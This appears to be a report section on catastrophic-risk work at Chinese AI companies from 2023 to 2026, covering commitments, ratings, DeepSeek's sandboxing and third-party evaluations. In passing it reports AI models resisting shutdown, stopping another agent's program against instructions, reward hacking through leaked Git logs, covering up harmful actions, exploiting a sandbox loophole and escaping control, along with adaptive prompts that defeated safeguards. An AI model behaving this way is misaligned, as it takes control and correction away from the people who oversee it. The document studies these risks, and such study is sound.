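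In the most plausible account, the early authors became worried largely through reading, and a few through colleagues. EA-linked organisations then made the worry much more visible abroad and probably more specific. Chinese institutions decided which parts of it became official, and mostly left out the most demanding ones. Without these foreign organisations, there would still have been Chinese warnings, but probably fewer joint statements and much less in English.

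The written record may exaggerate the intermediaries' importance. A large share of the English-language evidence comes from Concordia, MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Oliver Guest, who co-wrote both the advice on dialogues and the main study of China's safety network. They all know their own contacts best. Chinese scientists also have little reason to publicise a foreign movement's help in a country where a university committee can be nervous about a student reading group with ties to Oxford.

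Better evidence is mostly hard to get. The first drafts of the IDAIS statements would show whether the organisers or the scientists introduced the main proposals. Letters or emails from around 2019 and 2020 might show whether Yao and Zeng raised the subject with foreign colleagues or the colleagues raised it with them. The committee's records should show whether Concordia's staff helped to draft the loss-of-control passages in the official frameworks. If they did, that would be a direct route from an EA-linked founder to Chinese policy.

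The state-backed account would look much stronger if Chinese institutions paid to continue the dialogues after Open Philanthropy's successor and Tallinn stopped funding them. The easiest test would be to repeat Zeng's 2021 survey with an added question about where each respondent first came across the idea that AI could end humanity.

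## Catastrophic risk inside Chinese AI companies, 2023 to 2026

No head of a Chinese AI company signed the extinction statement of May 2023, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. The signatories from Chinese institutions were all academics, including Zhang Ya-Qin, who had left Baidu four years earlier. No one from a Chinese AI company attended the first IDAIS meeting that October.

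Until the autumn of 2026, the scientists' warnings had little visible effect at most large Chinese developers. The main exception was Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 and the call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

### Promises without thresholds

Chinese companies had made safety promises before then. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company that joined promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

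Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, signed the commitments. According to AI Frontiers, none had fulfilled them by the autumn of 2025, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere.

A Chinese version followed on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies endorsed commitments launched by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. These signatories were much more prominent, and included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, attack their own models to find faults, protect their data and infrastructure, and allow outside oversight. They also promised research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots.

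These promises are reasonable, but they emphasize thresholds less than the Seoul commitments did. A company could keep all of them without deciding what test result would make it stop, and arguably with a safety team of only three people.

CAICT followed up by asking the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most voluntary schemes do less, but the reports were meant to help CAICT compile good practice, and didn't help customers or foreign researchers check anything.

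In July 2025 the industry commitments reappeared under CnAISDA's name. The new text put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then the best-known Chinese AI company in the world, was missing from the second round. It is unclear whether it refused or made no effort to join.

The same month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks. The framework covers where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. The two organisations also used software from Britain's AI safety institute to test Chinese and foreign models against the framework, and published the results. The three Seoul signatories had promised to do this work but hadn't, and the laboratory did it voluntarily.

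### How outsiders rated the companies

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has a panel of experts grade leading AI companies on safety. In July 2025 the panel gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI an F, and gave its best mark, a C+, to Anthropic. That December the three Chinese companies it graded got a D or lower, as did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledged that voluntary self-regulation matters less in China, where the state already regulates AI. The grades are therefore better evidence of missing documents than of dangerous models. But the documents were sometimes missing because nobody had done the safety work. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, DeepSeek didn't appear to have done any safety testing on its V3.2 model before releasing it in December 2025.

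Concordia AI tests the models themselves by running standard benchmarks and trying to get past their safeguards. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and covers 15 developers around the world, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

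The platform's later reports are not very reassuring. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to the headlines in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results are global, not specific to Chinese companies. Part of the increase may also be due to more capable models, which pose more risk under the same safeguards.

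Meanwhile, Chinese AI safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which draws on Concordia's database. Most of the notable papers seem to have come from universities and public institutes. In March 2025, for example, a vice-dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 leading models had to make decisions about wars, pandemics and similar emergencies. Many models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and those with stronger reasoning were often worse.

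A few papers had company authors. Researchers at Alibaba studied whether a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model supervise them. Someone at the social media company Xiaohongshu worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on how people might check an AI more capable than they are by judging critiques of its critiques. Both papers are about keeping control of superhuman systems, so some people inside companies knew about the problem, though it was nobody's main job.

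The only available estimate of how many people at Chinese AI companies work mainly on catastrophic risk comes from CMLKevin and Sun, the founders of the Chinese safety community that runs courses for company staff. In November 2026 they estimated that each of the main Chinese developers had five to ten people working on "alignment and harm reduction". They qualified this with "afaik" (as far as I know) and didn't explain how they counted.

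They were also raising money, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage, but because they teach company staff, they are better placed to guess than almost anyone else outside the companies. The estimate presumably excludes people who check models for political content, which is a much more established job.

### What DeepSeek's founder signed

In September 2026 DeepSeek published a paper on the computer system in which it trains AI agents. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed last among more than 100 authors. The paper drew attention for one phrase, "Agent execution is untrustworthy", which Thorbecke (2026) called a blunt warning in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

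The phrase is less dramatic in context. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) list seven properties of agent training that the system has to cope with. The phrase is the heading of the sixth, and the seventh is that agent training is "interruptible". They explain that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other jobs on the same machines. None of this is a prediction of catastrophe, and Liang's name on the paper isn't comparable to Yao's on an extinction-risk text.

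DeepSeek's engineering puts some of the scientists' ideas into practice on a small scale. The company trains its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments where they can run commands without affecting anything else. One unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. A single gateway connects them to the servers that train the model, and network rules determine which outside sites each sandbox may contact.

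Agents can also create their own projects and grant permissions within them, but an agent can't grant a permission it doesn't hold or exceed the limits of the project above it. This is roughly the Beijing red line on power seeking, in a form that a computer can enforce. The engineers presumably wanted to keep the cluster running, but the rule would also help against an agent that sought more power.

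The isolation is imperfect because many of the sandboxes are containers, which share the core of the operating system with the machine that runs them. The authors acknowledge that containers aren't always appropriate for security-sensitive tasks. For those tasks they have virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation but use more memory and start more slowly.

They also tried to limit reward hacking, or cheating in training. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) led with the finding on reward hacking. The problem is common. CMLKevin and Sun say that two thirds of the training environments that the phone maker Xiaomi released with a recent model had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to code. If the log contains the solution, an agent can look it up.

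### New departments and held-back data

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went further the following month. Its AI research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier AI laboratory, according to the Shanghai newspaper The Paper, cited in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI also calls its work on catastrophic risks "Preparedness".

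ByteDance's new model safety and alignment department will write specifications for how models should behave, test them, train them to stay within their authorised limits and monitor them. It will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to the head of Seed, ByteDance's AI lab (TechNode, *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department*, 2026). The existing Responsible AI team and some of the staff who work on chat models are moving into the department, so the change is partly a reorganisation.

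The search for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, is new. Ten is few for a company of ByteDance's size, but it would at least double a typical Chinese safety team if CMLKevin and Sun are roughly right. Seed also promised the department computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The computing power matters more than the hiring, if Seed delivers it, because safety researchers can't do much on large models without chips.

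On 4 November, Tencent released Hy4, which it ranks among the world's leading open-source models (Tencent, 2026). It had limited the cybersecurity material in the model's training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site that retold the Reuters story, reports that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but kept tasks on finding software flaws and helping to fix them.

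In April, the London IDAIS group had asked open-weight developers for something similar on biology. A weakness of Tencent's version is that a model good at defence will also be of some use to an attacker, since finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it.

Tencent's own testers found no sign that Hy4 made hacking riskier or gave substantial help with harmful biological experiments. Two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, worked with Tencent on tests before the release, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Tencent planned to publish the model's weights and a safety report in the days after the launch, so outsiders had only the company's summary on launch day.

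Two other developers took smaller steps. Concordia's newsletter reported in September that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot AI had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi model. Most of the changes that autumn therefore concerned misuse, especially hacking. The main exceptions were ByteDance's department and the tests of DeepSeek's models.

### Two tests of DeepSeek

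DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its flagship model. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed not to review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides fixed the fee in advance so that it didn't depend on the outcome. Concordia's report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), came out in late November.

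These are good terms, though Concordia also consults for AI companies and would presumably like more such commissions. Its testers had only ordinary API access, as a customer would, so they couldn't examine the model's training or inner workings. The report appeared more than three months after the version it covers. Its findings may help DeepSeek with its next model, but they came too late for readers deciding whether to use this one when it was new.

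Concordia compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The comparison covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make some risky laboratory work easier.

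The model's safety had improved a lot since April, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when attackers adapted their prompts to get around the safeguards. Guardrails, the extra protections around a model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

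On loss of control, Concordia found that the model had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, though it sometimes resisted being switched off. A month earlier, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, had found similar results in a smaller DeepSeek model, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports.

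| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Funding from DeepSeek | Yes | No |
| Interfered with shutdown | 40% of relevant cases | 39% of tests, after a warning that shutdown was imminent |
| With an added precaution | 12%, with guardrails | 2%, with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown |

The two figures near 40 per cent come from different models and probably different tests, so their closeness may be a coincidence. The low figure in Fangcun's test suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its job and stopped resisting once told that shutdown was fine. Fangcun's researchers thought so too. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that agent alone.

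That is still a problem, because an operator in an emergency may not have given the right instruction beforehand. Russell predicted this problem for machines with fixed objectives. In both studies, however, the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and nobody knows whether it would behave better or worse in ordinary use.

### Why the companies were slower than the professors

Competition is the most obvious explanation. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites. Company employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that many people see slowing development as too costly. American export controls make this worse because safety teams and model training compete for scarce chips.

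Scarce chips can't explain everything, though. A few capable people could write down the thresholds at which a company would stop after some meetings, and the Seoul signatories had nine months to do it. It seems more likely that they saw little to gain from publishing a text that rivals could ignore and journalists could quote.

Feng (2026) describes a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between Liang of DeepSeek and potential investors. In it, Liang repeatedly presented "restraint" as central to the company, but he meant low prices, modest profits and open-source models. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, Liang's idea of responsibility is to give powerful AI to everybody.

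Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another explanation in the autumn of 2026. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel them. He also mentioned the need for balance.

In 2023 a researcher in Hangzhou could reasonably think of loss of control as somebody else's problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, later found that DeepSeek V4 did worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested on some tests the report left out. Concordia also found that V4 Pro was behind the best models in dangerous abilities.

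By 2026 this was much less convincing. In its summary of *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), The Star said that Chinese-powered agents had learnt to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure. Frontier Security, an American firm, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is also further along in using AI to improve AI than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Xu's remark is also an odd basis for safety policy, since it amounts to making AI more capable to find out whether it can be controlled.

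Some Chinese developers take the danger seriously and distrust the people who warn about it. On 14 September 2026, a core developer at DeepSeek wrote on WeChat that humanity had never hesitated to do things that would destroy it, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). He argued that if he quit, or even sabotaged his own model's training, other companies' models would keep improving and crush him, so he had to join a "cruel arms race".

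He most feared that a few companies would control the best AI while everyone else made do with weak versions, and he counted DeepSeek among the companies that might do this. He wanted advanced AI to be open and cheap, and didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to make it so. He compared Anthropic getting advanced AI first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted this was somewhat exaggerated. The post had more than 100,000 views within two days. He then explained that it was only his personal opinion and that its point hadn't been to attack Anthropic.

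This is one engineer's post, and its popularity probably owes a lot to its mention of Hitler, but it clearly states a position that neither Yao nor the American companies hold. The engineer agrees with Yao that AI could be ruinous but draws the opposite conclusion about open models. On this view, a call from Anthropic to slow down looks like a leading company asking its competitors to stop. This can explain why Chinese companies ignored calls for a pause, but not why they did so little testing, because a company that distrusts Anthropic can still test its own models.

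State rules probably explain more about testing. Chinese developers must pass a safety assessment that mostly covers political and illegal content, so their managers have a department whose duties include safety, a regulator to satisfy and a clear idea of what counts as failure. Companies tested for what officials checked, and no comparable requirement covered loss of control.

The lack of a movement that sends recruits also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from the other factors. China has produced plenty of safety papers, so it has people with the right skills, but few of them have the sense of mission or the network that such a movement provides. This is starting to change. The Cognitive Revolution reports that a safety institute has opened at a leading Chinese university and that speakers in China openly want to build hubs like Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley,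 and its London counterpart LISA.

Competition and the content rules together probably explain most of the gap. Being behind was a good excuse until about 2025. Few people inside the companies objected, probably because committed recruits were scarce.

### Concern has not stopped the race in the West

Chinese companies would not necessarily have behaved very differently if their founders had signed more statements. The three Western companies whose heads signed in 2023 have been racing one another ever since. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic mentioned existential dangers to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The most serious escape so far involved an OpenAI model, although OpenAI had a preparedness team years before ByteDance did.

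Concern inside Western companies has led to published frameworks, larger safety teams, outside tests and employees who complain in public. These make it easier to notice when something goes wrong, but they have not made any leading company stop development. Developers in California usually give the same reason for carrying on as the DeepSeek developer did, that others would win if they stopped.

The Chinese and Western companies differ greatly in staffing and disclosure but fairly little in what they are willing to give up.

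### What moved the companies in 2026

The scientists had been warning in public for three years before the companies visibly changed, and then several companies changed within about three months. This timing suggests that an event in 2026 prompted the change. The obvious candidate is the OpenAI escape in July, because a risk that had been discussed as a future possibility was now in the news, at a company much like their own.

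In October Tencent said that agents linked to its cloud business, used to test other companies' models, had unexpectedly searched for information in Amap, Alibaba's map service. It found no evidence that anyone had chosen the target on purpose, and promised tighter control of its agents' internet access. Tencent's Hy4 model came out the following month. DeepSeek's engineers could see their own agents cheating in training, so they knew about the problem without a warning from a Turing Award winner.

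Concordia's newsletter reported in early September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, and the third version of the official framework followed on 14 September. ByteDance's department, whose remit covers agents exceeding their authority and biological weapons, came a month later. As a large company that depends on official goodwill, ByteDance would have noticed the regulator's concerns.

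Foreign regulators may have mattered as well, particularly to DeepSeek. The title of Concordia's report uses "systemic risk", the European Union's term for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice names cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Concordia tested for all of these except radiological and nuclear risks. The report also mentions that the European AI Office had invited Concordia to a workshop on the requirements for independent evaluators. DeepSeek hasn't explained why it commissioned the report, but keeping access to European customers would be a good reason.

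Seed itself gave a commercial reason for working on safety. In its recruitment post, it called safety and alignment core capabilities that will decide whether models can be deployed at scale. A company that wants to sell agents to banks and hospitals has to show, for example, that the agents won't delete files. This worry is much narrower than extinction, but some of the same research would help with both.

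There is least evidence that the scientists directly influenced the companies that changed most. Nobody from DeepSeek or Tencent had signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. ByteDance's former head of research had signed the Beijing red lines two and a half years before the new department was created, but there is no sign that his signature led to it. The strongest case that the scientists persuaded a company is Z.ai, whose leaders had repeatedly signed their texts before it released GLM-5.3 in stages, but fear of hackers would be enough to explain the staged release.

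Their indirect influence is easier to see. When DeepSeek and Tencent wanted outside testers, they could hire Concordia and Fangcun, which both came out of the small circle around Tsinghua and the Beijing safety community. Concordia had spent a year building tests for loss of control before any large Chinese developer is known to have paid for one. Without such groups, a worried company in the autumn of 2026 could still have tested its models for hacking, but it would have had more trouble finding someone in Beijing who knew how to test whether a model would resist being switched off.
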